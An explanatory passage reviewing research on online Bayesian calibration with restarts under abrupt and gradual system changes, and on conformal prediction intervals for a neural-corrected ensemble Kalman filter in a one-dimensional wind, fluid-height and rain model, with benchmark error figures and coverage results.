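Xu and Park's *Online Bayesian calibration under gradual and abrupt system changes* (2026) combines parameter estimation with restarts. Wizwand's *Online Bayesian calibration on Plant-simulation Sudden(5)* (2026), a page on a site that collects benchmark results, compares three versions of the method with a data assimilation baseline and with repeated calibration on a window of recent data. Wizwand also lists results for gradual drift. The table gives the typical error in the estimated parameters:

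| | Five abrupt changes | Gradual drift |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration with restarts, three versions | 0.96–1.06 | 0.79–0.81 |
| Data assimilation baseline | 4.26 | 9.56 |
| Calibration on a window of recent data | 6.02 | 3.94 |

One version restarted five times on average in the first test, and every restart was close to a real change. In the drift test, the three versions restarted between 7 and 18 times on average, although there was no abrupt change. The three versions had almost the same error, so the extra restarts did little harm. In another test, listed by Wizwand, there were three abrupt changes and one version restarted about ten times, but its parameter error was only 0.026, compared with 0.178 for the assimilation baseline.

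All these tests used simulations, and the size of the advantage depends on how well the researchers tuned the baseline. A filter with more parameter noise or stronger inflation might have followed the drift better.

Conformal prediction can also supply error bars for a filter. George, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) tried this in a one-dimensional model of wind, fluid height and rain in *Uncertainty quantification via conformal prediction in data assimilation*. A ten-member ensemble Kalman filter produced an analysis, and a neural network adjusted it to resemble the output of a slower, more accurate method that keeps rain non-negative and conserves mass. The researchers put conformal intervals around the network's output, using the slower method's analyses as the correct answers.

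The intervals contained those analyses about 90% of the time, as intended. They contained the true wind only 44–78% of the time, depending on the version, while a simple interval based on the ensemble's standard deviation contained it 80% of the time. The intervals did not allow for the slower method's own errors. Conformal intervals worked much better for rain, whose errors are far from Gaussian. They contained the true value about 90% of the time, compared with 32% for the ensemble's interval.

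George and colleagues also used the intervals to decide how much random noise to add to the ensemble members, a form of additive inflation. Adding the noise to the network's output, which then started the next forecast, reduced errors in all three variables, but adding it to the filter's own analysis made no noticeable difference. Only the first arrangement fed the network's corrections into the next forecast, so those corrections may account for part of the improvement.

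The noise was also a crude estimate of the analysis error. Its standard deviation was half the width of a 90% interval. For Gaussian errors, that is 1.64 times the standard deviation of the errors, so the noise had 2.7 times their variance. The researchers drew it independently at each grid point, so it contained none of the correlations that a filter needs to correct unobserved variables.
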